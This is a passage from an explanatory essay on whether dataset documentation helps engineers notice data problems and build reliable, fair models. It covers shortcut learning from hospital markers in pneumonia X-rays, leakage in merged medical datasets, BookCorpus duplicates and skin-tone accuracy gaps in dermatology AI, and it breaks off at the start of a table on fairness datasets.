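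Engineers who noticed the same imbalance wanted to correct it in different ways. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, and others wanted the photographs to match the stores' customers or the US population. One wanted the photographs to match the criminal population, which could have built past patterns of policing into the system. Two considered darkening the faces of light-skinned people. One dropped the idea because facial features also differ between groups, and the other planned to automate it.

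They also disagreed about which mistakes mattered most. An engineer in the datasheet group preferred extra false alarms to missed thieves. An engineer without a datasheet doubted that saving a $500 ring was worth a false alarm that could put an innocent shopper's life at risk. A datasheet can help with the first disagreement by giving the proportions of each group, but it cannot settle how much harm to shoppers the chain should accept.

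Nobody in the experiment had to find a replacement dataset, persuade a manager to pay for it or train a model. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about whether engineers notice problems with a dataset, a little about how they decide what to do, and none about whether they act on those decisions.

### Practitioners who had to write the answers

The engineers in this experiment had a detailed and fairly candid datasheet because a researcher had written it for them. Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied what happens when practitioners write their own (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 2022). They interviewed 14 people at one large technology company in the summer of 2020, sent them a 15-page form with 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed them again. Only one of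 the 11 completed datasheets they analysed had consistently detailed answers.

| Question, paraphrased | What practitioners answered |
|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | One wrote only that it was for training a particular model |
| Does each record have a label? Describe it. | One wrote that the comments had labels, but not what the labels were |
| How many records are there? | One wrote "> 2 billion" |
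| Are there tasks the dataset should not serve? | Five answered "no" in some form, and others gave only legal or policy limits |
| Will you keep supporting older versions? Explain how. | Several wrote only "yes" |

Some of the difficulty came from the questions. Practitioners did not know how much detail to give, or whether several combined sources counted as one dataset. Ten of the 14 chose data that their company collected continuously, although datasheets were designed for datasets that rarely change. One was unsure what collection period to give for data that the company had been gathering since its founding. Others objected to the question about future harms because they could not predict the future.

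The practitioners also mostly wrote for themselves. Many used terms that an outsider would not know. When they could not answer a question, they often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague for help. One said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," and these habits are understandable in a company that rewards other work.

Most practitioners did not connect the questions with responsible AI, the effort to make AI systems fair, safe and respectful of privacy, until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even one trained as their team's responsible AI contact mentioned it only after listing other benefits and being prompted. They cared more about whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset than about whether using it was a good idea. A few found the questions thought-provoking, which modestly supports the idea that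 writing a datasheet prompts reflection.

The interviews also suggest that engineers may read documentation less at work than participants did in Boyd's experiment. One practitioner complained that most colleagues glance at the team's documentation page and then set up a meeting to ask questions. Several thought the best guide to a dataset was the code that produced it. People who download an open dataset usually cannot arrange such a meeting, so they may read the documentation more carefully, but they also have nobody to ask about what it leaves out.

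Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions at once, without adapting it to the participants' work, which is not what Gebru and colleagues intended. People might also take more care over a document they planned to publish. Still, the short answers show what a company could get if it only emailed the form to its staff.

### Prompts that appear during the work

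One possible remedy is to put documentation questions in the software people already use. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool that displays the sections of a model card next to the programmer's code. It explains each section, links to good examples and lists any empty sections when the user exports the card.

The study randomly divided 16 data scientists into two groups of eight, one with the tool and one without. All participants learned about model cards beforehand, then received some code and a flawed, incomplete card. In two tasks of about 20 minutes each, they chose or built a model and updated the card.

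Three people in the group with the tool added information about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, and nobody in the other group did. If the tool had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 20% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so chance is again a plausible explanation. The evidence is weaker still because a technical fault kept one of the three from using the tool until the end of the second task. That person may have needed little or no help from the prompts.

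The tool did not help people correct false statements in the cards, though its prompts may have drawn attention to missing topics. Bhat and colleagues had planted three contradictions between the card and the code, so each group of eight had 24 chances to correct one. The group with the tool corrected nine and the other group ten. The team also acknowledges that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, because everyone had just heard about model cards.

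A data scientist could also document that a model uses race without deciding whether it should. They could fill in the ethics section as the software requires and leave the model unchanged.

### Choosing between datasets and models

*Rethinking Dataset Discovery with DataScout* (2025) comes closer to testing how people choose data. Twelve people with data science experience each looked for a dataset they actually wanted, using three search tools in random order. The tools were Kaggle's search, a search that compared meanings instead of keywords, and DataScout, which also suggested searches and filters. DataScout used a language model to describe how each promising dataset could help with the person's task and where it would fall short.

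| Search tool | Found a promising dataset | Average time to judge a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 7 of 12 | 134 seconds |
| Search by meaning | 6 of 12 | 115 seconds |
| DataScout | 10 of 12 | 37 seconds |

One participant wanted to predict basketball results from LaMelo Ball's three-point shots. The participant quickly rejected a dataset covering 2008 to 2014 after reading a note, written for that task, explaining that the data ended before Ball joined the professional league in 2020. An ordinary dataset card might give the same dates, but the reader would have to work out why they mattered.

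However, participants judged their own success, and nobody trained a model to test whether the chosen datasets were any good. Participants also downloaded fewer datasets for closer inspection when they had the notes. This saves time if the notes are right, but someone who relies on a wrong note may never open the file that would expose the mistake. The new filters and suggested searches may also account for some of the improvement.

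*RiskRAG* (2025) describes a larger experiment on choosing models. Thirty-eight developers each picked one of two models for a task, such as writing subtitles for broadcasts. They then read about a real incident in which a similar system had failed and a risk report on each model. After that, they could change their choice. Each developer did this twice, once with the risk sections of ordinary model cards and once with longer, more structured reports that software had written from other model cards and records of past incidents.

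With the new reports, developers named more risks and more ways to reduce them. They changed their choice in 82% of cases, compared with 76% for the ordinary sections, a difference of only two people. The researchers had deliberately paired models of similar quality, so there was no right choice and switching was not necessarily an improvement. The developers also read about the incident both times, which alone might have changed many minds.

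Participants' confidence in their choices fell after they read the reports. The average drop was larger with the new reports, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lower confidence can be good if people had been too sure of themselves, but this experiment cannot show whether participants became better judges of the models or only more hesitant.

### When engineers had to build the model

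Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what engineers built. They asked about 400 engineers to write programs that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Their programs then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

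The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- The first received training data with a realistic selection problem, which made the sample biased against women.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the biased data and a simple reminder that it might be biased.
- The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

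Representative data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers spending more hours on the task and responding more strongly to incentives when they had better data.

The reminder made predictions more accurate but mostly did not make them less biased. Bias here means error in a consistent direction. A program that scores every woman ten points too low is biased, while one that scores half of the women ten points too high and the other half ten points too low is inaccurate but not biased on average. The reminder mainly reduced the second kind of error, perhaps because it made engineers more careful in general without showing them how to correct the sample.

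The technical paper had mixed results. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most did not follow the advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had anticipated in the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the techniques. The engineers who understood the paper may have been more skilled to begin with, so their success doesn't prove that better explanations would help everyone.

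This experiment is the best evidence of a gap between noticing a problem and fixing it, although nobody in it received a datasheet. A good datasheet would be more specific than the reminder. It could explain, for instance, that the sample left out many women with high scores, which an engineer might find easier to act on than a general warning. But most of the fourth group, who had both a warning and a method, still did not use the method.

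Dataset creators who know their sample is skewed should therefore correct it if they can, instead of only describing the problem and leaving each user to solve it. If they cannot collect the missing records, they could publish the data with weights, which are numbers that make underrepresented people count for more in training. Users would still have to apply the weights, but they would not have to work out the correction from a paper.

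## How documentation affects the reliability of trained models

A model is reliable if it works about as well in use as it did in testing. Some dataset faults can produce a bad model that still scores well in testing, and these faults are often hard to see in the data alone. Documentation can help by supplying information needed to check for them.

| Recorded fact | Fault it can expose | Check it makes possible |
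|---|---|---|
| Where each record came from | Shortcuts: the model recognises the hospital instead of the disease | Score the model separately for each hospital |
| Source datasets and patient identifiers | Duplicates and leakage: test records also appear in the training data | Look for the same records or patients in both |
| Collection dates | Drift: conditions changed after the collection | Train on older records and test on newer ones |
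| Labelling method | Label error: some of the answers are wrong | Ask an expert to relabel a sample |

### A model that only recognises the hospital

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest scans, 40% of which show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 5% of which do. A developer pools the scans and trains a model to give higher scores to those more likely to show pneumonia. The model learns only to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the image, and scores every scan from A higher than every scan from B.

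Researchers often evaluate such models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The pooled data contain 450 scans with pneumonia (400 from A and 50 from B) and 1,550 without (600 from A and 950 from B). Pairing each scan that shows pneumonia with each one that doesn't gives 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 possible pairs.

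| Scan with pneumonia | Scan without | Number of pairs | Model's ordering | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 380,000 | Right | 380,000 |
| From A | From A | 240,000 | Tie | 120,000 |
| From B | From B | 47,500 | Tie | 23,750 |
| From B | From A | 30,000 | Wrong | 0 |

The AUC across both hospitals is 523,750 ÷ 697,500, or about 0.75. But within either hospital, every scan has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50. The model would be useless to a doctor at A or B, but a reader who saw only the 0.75 could think it was promising.

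If the developer follows the usual practice of setting aside a random fifth of the scans for testing, the test set will have roughly the same mix of hospitals and the AUC will still be about 0.75, so the fault will go unnoticed. A column giving the hospital for each scan would expose it, because the developer could then calculate the AUC for A and B separately. A sentence in the datasheet saying that the scans came from two hospitals would be a useful warning, but it would not be enough to do the calculation. The column can use the codes "A" and "B" instead of the hospitals' names, which helps if the publisher is worried about privacy.

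### The pneumonia study behind the example

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in real X-rays. They trained models on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and used images from Indiana University's hospital network as an outside test. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Ranking X-rays only by source, with all Mount Sinai images above all NIH ones, gave an AUC of 0.861.

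A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so a large part of its apparent performance on the combined images came from telling the hospitals apart.

The pooled score was misleading, but pooling did not clearly make the model worse. Models trained on Mount Sinai or NIH images alone scored 0.756 and 0.725 respectively at Indiana, slightly below the pooled model. To test whether uneven disease rates could actually make a model worse, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

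| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every uneven mix raised the score on new images from the same hospitals and lowered it on images from Indiana. The models that scored highest on the same hospitals' images also scored lowest on Indiana's. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the pattern is what we would expect if the models had learned to rely on which hospital an X-ray came from.

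A separate model correctly identified which hospital the image came from for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Hiding the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

Even a column that records each image's hospital can be too coarse. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. A model could tell the two departments apart perfectly, and their pneumonia rates differed (41.1% and 32.8%, respectively). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images by hand.

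The researchers could diagnose the fault because they had assembled the data themselves and knew which hospital each image came from. Even so, they thought to calculate the score for ranking by hospital alone only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis. The screening task was simulated, so knowing each image's hospital let them explain a misleading score but did not prevent harm to any patient.

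### Mammograms with a documented divide

Users may pool a dataset's parts even when its creators have described a divide of this kind. The Chinese Mammography Database's creators described its two parts when they published it. One part has biopsy-confirmed labels of benign or malignant, and the other has cases with known molecular subtypes of cancer. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, found cancer in 50.9% of the breasts in the first part and 98.4% in the second. Each patient's identifier begins with D1 or D2, depending on the part, and this prefix alone predicts cancer with an AUC of 0.775, calculated in the same way as for hospitals A and B.

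The team had planned to use both parts together but changed the plan when a crude measure of image texture predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.63, above their preset limit of 0.60. The creators' description had not been enough to prevent the mistake, though the prefixes helped the team find its cause. The team then found that the records in the first part came in long runs of the same diagnosis, so a patient's serial number predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.993. A model that sees only the images cannot read the serial number, but anyone who used the order of the records would get misleading results.

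Another dataset, from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, had a fault that none of the descriptions mentioned by the team would have revealed. In a copy from Kaggle, the images that radiologists rated as suspicious never had the same dimensions as those they rated as normal. Image size and shape alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.979. Resizing every image to the same dimensions, a standard step in training, left differences in texture that still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.847.

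Toufah and colleagues suspect that somebody exported or cropped the two groups differently, but they could not confirm it. A record of how the publisher made each file might have shown whether they were right. But for this kind of fault, a quick test is more dependable than a better datasheet. Training a model on the image dimensions of 2,000 files takes only seconds, and a publisher who did not notice the difference could not have documented it.

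All three researchers work for a company that develops mammography software, and two have applied for a patent on checks of this kind. They have published their code and results, so others can repeat most of the tests. But they did not measure how much a trained model would exploit these faults.

### Merged datasets and repeated records

A source list is most useful for finding leakage. Suppose a model gets 70% of new patients' records right but has memorized every record in its training data. If a fifth of the test records are copies of training records, the model will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76% on the test, but its accuracy on new patients will still be 70%.

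Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to October 2020 that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Of 319 relevant papers, 258 failed a quality check, mostly because they did not describe their methods well enough for anyone to repeat them. The team examined the other 61 closely and judged that none of the models had potential for clinical use.

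Thirty-two of the 61 papers used public datasets. The reviewers describe some of these as "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from other datasets and republished under a new name. The maker of one merged several collections without realising that one of them already contained another. In one of the papers, the researchers believed they had tested their model on outside data, but the test dataset included both datasets they had trained it on.

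A complete list of sources on the dataset's page would have given those researchers a good chance of avoiding the mistake. But the reviewers traced the overlap, so at least some of the information was already available to anyone willing to look.

Another problem was that 16 of the 61 papers took their comparison X-rays from a pneumonia dataset in which all the patients were children aged one to five, and often did not mention this. Since the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could do very well by telling adults from young children. Many of the papers also gave the dataset the wrong name, because their copy came from Kaggle.

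This is a more extreme version of the two-hospital example. If every COVID-19 case is an adult and every other case is a child, a model can reach an AUC of 1 just by recognising the age group. A developer also can't calculate a separate AUC for each age group, because each contains only COVID-19 cases or only other cases. An age column would reveal the problem, but fixing it would require X-rays of adults without COVID-19.

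Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from chest X-rays. A model could still identify which dataset an image came from, with AUCs of 0.92 or higher, and could predict a COVID-19 diagnosis with an AUC of 0.68.

Merging datasets can cause leakage even when each has a careful, official split between training and test data. CBIS-DDSM, a mammography dataset, has one collection of masses and another of calcifications (small deposits of calcium). Neither collection has a patient in both its training and test data. But when Toufah and colleagues combined them, 31 patients appeared in both, because they had training images in one collection and test images in the other. Patient identifiers made the overlap easy to find.

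Such identifiers, or even a count of patients, are often missing. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a review of cervical screening datasets, found that nearly all of them came with the number of images but only 46.4% with the number of patients. If a dataset has 5,000 images, a developer needs to know whether they show 5,000 women or 200. With 200, a random split would put images of the same woman in both the training and test data.

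Some dataset creators use metadata to check for faults before release. *The RSNA Abdominal Traumatic Injury CT (RATIC) Dataset* (2024) describes checking that each exam had its own patient and exam identifiers, to reduce the risk of leakage. This is probably the clearest case here of metadata helping to prevent a fault, although it is unknown how many duplicates would otherwise have reached users.

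### What dates and labelling methods can reveal

Drift is harder to detect than duplication because every record can be correct when it was collected. A hospital may later buy new scanners, or a virus may change. A random split will hide the change because the training and test data will contain the same mix of old and new records. A developer who knows when each record was collected can train on the older records and check whether the model scores lower on the newer ones.

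If a dataset records when its X-rays were taken, researchers can test a COVID-19 model on those from before the pandemic. These X-rays cannot show COVID-19, so every positive result is a false positive. Roberts and colleagues recommend this test to anyone who claims that a model detects features specific to the disease.

Collection dates can help show that a model's performance has changed over time, but not why. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) tested a model on 5,893 more recent patients in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, and also considered clinical factors, patients' demographics and how the images were taken. Without such details, a developer who saw performance drop would not know whether the scanners, the patients or the virus had caused it. But most of the datasets that Rondina and Arda and their colleagues audited lacked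 even a documented collection period, and Zech and colleagues could not obtain one for the Indiana X-rays.

Labelling methods matter because the same word can stand for different judgements. The three sources in the pneumonia study illustrate this well:

- At Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels by hand.
- At NIH, software applied handwritten rules to the reports.
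- At Mount Sinai, software learned from 405 hand-labelled reports, and counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility.

Part of Mount Sinai's very high pneumonia rate may therefore come from generous labelling, though its patients were also sicker. Someone who saw only a column of ones and zeros could not know this, and might reasonably conclude that a third of the X-rays showed definite pneumonia.

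In the COVID-19 review, 27 of the 32 papers with public data had an unclear risk of bias in their labels, generally because the researchers accepted the labels that came with the dataset. Many of the public repositories let anyone contribute images and did not guarantee that the cases were confirmed. A note on how doctors made each diagnosis would have let researchers drop the doubtful cases, or at least report results with and without them.

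The effect of the labelling method is difficult to measure. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compares four standard image models on two sets of children's X-rays. On a public dataset from Guangzhou, the best model had an average F1 score of 0.84. On a dataset from Hainan, where doctors had used X-rays, clinical signs and laboratory identification of the pathogen, one model's average score was 0.19 lower, and its score for viral pneumonia was 0.32 lower. The researchers conclude that the good results on public data are spurious. That may be right, but the hospital and the patients also differed, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences caused the drop.

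### BookCorpus and C4

In these medical datasets, a few missing facts made a test score hard to trust. BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published ebooks from the website Smashwords, had almost no documentation. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT introduced it in the mid-2010s with only a short paragraph and six summary statistics. Google then used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it for its early GPT models.

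Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus years after models trained on it had come out. They answered the datasheet questions by Gebru and colleagues and compared the answers with the dataset's files.

| Original description | What the files contained |
|---|---|
| 11,038 books | 7,185 different books; the other 3,853 files were repeats |
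| Only books of more than 20,000 words | 655 shorter files, many of them probably cut off, and 98 empty ones |
| 16 genres, with romance the largest | 26.1% romance, compared with 16.0% of all books listed on Smashwords in 2021 |

The duplicates seem to come partly from the creators storing the books in one folder per genre, with many books in several folders. Six books appeared five times each. Training on such data repeats some books more often than others for no good reason, and the model may be more likely to memorise them.

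This documentation came from an audit, too late to affect BERT or the early GPT models. An earlier datasheet might have prevented the problem if the dataset's creators had carefully counted the books for it, because they would probably have noticed that a third of the files were repeats. If they had filled it in without looking at the files again, they would presumably have repeated the incorrect count of 11,038 that they had already published.

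It is also unclear how much harm the duplicates did. Bandy and Vincent did not compare models trained with and without them, and they point out that the duplicates may not have mattered for the dataset's original purpose of matching books with films. They cannot be sure that their files, which they obtained through a security flaw on the creators' website, are exactly the ones that Google and OpenAI used.

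A retrospective datasheet can contain mistakes too. To estimate how many authors had contributed to the dataset, Bandy and Vincent multiplied by 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and so got about 3,490 authors instead of about 3,210. The error is harmless, but it shows why users should check even a careful datasheet against the data when they can.

C4, a much larger collection of web text, was built to limit repetition, with only one copy kept of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. But when Jesse Dodge and colleagues documented C4 in 2021, after other researchers had already trained models on it, they found examples from standard language tests in the text. As with BookCorpus, users learned what was in the data only after outsiders examined it.

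### A checklist for public medical images

In medical imaging, a new checklist called TRAM-AI is meant to catch such problems before anyone trains a model. Yesil (2026), in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable*, reports that a panel of 33 experts cut 16 proposed items to 14, keeping those that at least 75% of the panel considered both critical and feasible. The panel's paper appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*.

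Researchers then tried the checklist on ten public datasets. Nine were in trusted repositories, nine were properly de-identified, and nine had a way to match images to patients. Only three had standard partition keys, which mark records for training or testing. Just one had automated checks for missing or damaged files in its archive.

Yesil's claim that developers cannot reliably split data without partition keys is slightly too strong. If developers can match images to patients, as was possible for nine of the ten datasets, they can keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. The keys are more important when several teams use the same dataset. If each team makes its own split, one team's test patients will be in another's training data, and leakage could affect any attempt to combine or compare their models.

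"Often unusable" is a strong claim to base on a pilot of ten datasets. The pilot shows that publishers can meet basic access and privacy requirements and still leave out things developers need. It does not show that models trained on the three datasets with partition keys are any better. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, makes a more modest claim for its checklist, which is meant to reveal weaknesses early but not to certify that a model is valid.

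### Comparing models built with and without documentation

These studies show that specific facts about a dataset can expose specific faults, and in several cases researchers found a fault because they had such a fact. This is good evidence that the information is useful, but much weaker evidence that publishing it leads ordinary developers to build more reliable models, because the people who found the faults were mostly researchers looking for them. None of the studies compares models built with documentation to similar models built without it.

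The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues is closer to what is needed because they tested the programs that engineers built, but none of the engineers received a datasheet. Most of those who received advice on correcting the data did not follow it, and developers might neglect a hospital column in the same way.

A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give the same pooled X-rays to several hundred developers, randomly choose which of them also receive a datasheet, and test every model on X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. A third group could receive a hospital code for each image but no datasheet. Comparing the groups would show whether developers benefit more from an explanation of the problem or from the codes they need to check for it.

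## How documentation affects the fairness of trained models

If a dataset of medical scans records which hospital each scan came from, a developer can check whether a model works at every hospital. Columns for skin tone, sex or age allow the same check across groups of people. Researchers define fairness in many ways, but the simplest test is whether a model works about as well for one group as for another. This test requires scoring each group separately, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation.

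Documentation could lead to a fairer model as follows:

1. The publisher records which group each person in the dataset belongs to.
2. A developer scores the model separately for each group.
3. The scores reveal a gap.
4. Somebody reduces the harm by collecting more data, giving some records more weight in training, or restricting where people use the model.

As with the hospitals, the developer needs a label for each record, not just a total for the whole dataset.

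### A gap hidden by the average

Suppose a developer tests a skin-cancer model on 1,000 photographs, of which 900 show light skin and 100 show dark skin.

| Skin tone | Photographs | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900 | 828 | 92% | ±1.8 points |
| Dark | 100 | 70 | 70% | ±9.0 points |
| All | 1,000 | 898 | 89.8% | ±1.9 points |

The overall accuracy of 89.8% is close to the accuracy for light skin because nine out of ten photographs show light skin. A reader who saw only the overall figure would not know that the model makes mistakes on 30% of the dark-skin photographs and 8% of the light-skin ones.

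The standard formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of photographs. For dark skin this is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 0.09, so the true accuracy is probably between 61% and 79%, which is clearly worse than 92%. If the test had included only 20 dark-skin photographs and the model had again scored 70%, the margin would be about 20 points. The true accuracy could be anything from 50% to 90%, and the developer would have little idea how serious the problem was.

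Dividing people more finely produces more small groups. Six skin types, two sexes and five age bands make 60 groups. Even if the model worked equally well for all of them, testing each group at the usual 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about three. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests that adjust for the size of each group and identify a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the test to detect unfairness. Developers should report such a group as untested, because finding no gap there is very little evidence that the model treats the group fairly.

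### Collecting, reweighting and restricting

Collecting more dark-skin photographs is the most direct response, though equal numbers may not be enough. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* describes a small comparison of two models, one for lighter skin and one for darker skin, that had the same number of images for training and testing. The model for darker skin still did worse. The researchers suggest that skin diseases may look more varied on darker skin and stand out less from it. If so, a model would need more images of darker skin than of lighter skin to do equally well.

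Reweighting is cheaper because it uses data the developer already has. With the same split of 900 light-skin and 100 dark-skin photographs, the developer could give each dark-skin photograph a weight of 5 and each light-skin photograph a weight of 5/9, so that each group's weights total 500. A mistake on a dark-skin photograph then counts nine times as much as a mistake on a light-skin one, so the model can no longer do well in training while doing poorly on dark-skin photographs.

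The cost is that a few photographs now have a large influence on the result. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² ÷ (900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5²) = 360

An average over the 1,000 weighted photographs is therefore only about as precise as an ordinary average over 360. The formula does not measure how much a model learns, but the same problem arises in training. The skin-tone label makes reweighting possible, but reweighting adds no photographs. If none of the 100 dark-skin photographs shows a melanoma under a toenail, reweighting cannot teach the model what one looks like. And if one of the 100 has the wrong diagnosis, that mistake also counts nine times as much.

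The developer could also tell clinics not to use the model on patients with dark skin. This would prevent some wrong diagnoses if clinics followed the advice, but those patients would not benefit from the model.

### Skin photographs with no skin tone

For years, developers who used public skin-cancer datasets could rarely do even the first calculation. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined 21 open datasets with 106,950 images.

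| Information about the patient | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Sex | 77.5% |
| Age | 76.4% |
| Part of the body | 74.4% |
| Fitzpatrick skin type | 2.1% |
| Ethnicity | 1.3% |

The Fitzpatrick scale runs from type I, very pale skin that burns easily, to type VI, the darkest. The review had skin-type information for 2,436 images, including 200 from a dataset whose publishers did not give a type for each image but stated that all showed type II or III. Ten of the 2,436 images showed type V and one showed type VI, so a model's accuracy on the type VI images could only be 0% or 100%.

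Some of the unlabelled images may show dark skin, but probably not many. Of the 14 datasets with a stated country of origin, 11 came only from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa.

Publishers had recorded age and sex for about three-quarters of the images. Wen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the patient information was missing partly because collecting it takes time and approvals, and partly because nobody had agreed on which facts matter most for skin images.

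Missing patient counts also make margins of error harder to estimate. Only eight of the datasets gave the number of patients, and those eight had 48,419 images of 5,130 people, an average of more than nine images per person. The 9-point margin in the example assumes 100 separate cases. If the 100 photographs showed only 11 people, the real uncertainty could be much larger, and a developer without patient counts would not know this.

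### Tests on more diverse images

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou et al., 2021) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), the first public dataset to combine diverse skin tones with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Leading models had AUCs 29% to 40% lower on DDI than in their original tests. Dark skin and uncommon diseases both contributed to the drop. Training methods meant to make models more robust could not correct the bias without diverse training data.

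Most later studies have also found a performance gap between lighter and darker skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) found that two medical models did worst on type VI skin, where MedGemma 1.5 scored 28.1% and LLaVA-Med 9.8%. These figures come from the makers of a competing model, who report that their own model reversed the gap.

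The cause of the gap is less certain. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports only a small skin-tone effect on DDI and asks whether differences in disease matter more. The 1,000 photographs show how this could happen. Suppose the model correctly identifies 94% of common diseases and 54% of rare ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. If rare diseases make up 5% of the light-skin photographs and 60% of the dark-skin ones, the accuracies are:

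- light skin: 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 54% = 92%
- dark skin: 0.40 × 94% + 0.60 × 54% = 70%

The scores are the same as before, but here skin tone has no effect on how well the model recognises any disease. The developer should collect more photographs of the rare diseases, but would need a diagnosis column as well as a skin-tone column to discover this. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* lists other possible explanations for apparent differences between skin tones, including the part of the body, how the image was taken and how patients were chosen.

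General-purpose chatbots have produced mixed results. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images and found it significantly less accurate for melanoma on skin types III to VI than on types I and II. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on Milk10K, a public dataset with a skin-tone label for each lesion. The study asked the model whether each lesion was malignant, using 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone groups. The results with magnified images alone were as follows.

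| Skin tone (1 is darkest) | Malignant lesions recognised | Benign lesions recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 47.7% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 68.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 45.5% | 41.3% |
| 5 | 47.9% | 63.6% | 55.4% |

Frederickson and colleagues conclude that performance was broadly consistent across skin tones. It did not decline on darker skin, but it varied widely, with the model recognising about four-fifths of the malignant lesions in the two darkest groups and fewer than half in the other three. The published rates imply that groups 2 and 4 each had 48 malignant lesions, and that the model recognised 40 in group 2 and 18 in group 4. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the groups may have had different kinds of cancer.

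Frederickson and colleagues compared groups using F1 scores, which combine missed cancers and false alarms. A missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy affect patients very differently, so developers should report the two errors separately. GPT-5.2 was also weak overall. It was correct about 56% of the time on a sample in which half the lesions were malignant, so equal accuracy across groups would not have made it useful.

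### Three popular datasets for fairness research

Skin-cancer researchers mostly lacked group labels. Researchers who develop general methods for making models fairer have relied on a few datasets that have these labels but also have serious flaws, which many users overlooked. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviews 558 articles on fairness published from 2014 to mid-2021 and briefly describes the 226 datasets used in them. Adult was the most popular, with 118 uses, followed by COMPAS with 81 and German Credit with 35.

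| Dataset | Contents | What a model predicts | A problem for fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|
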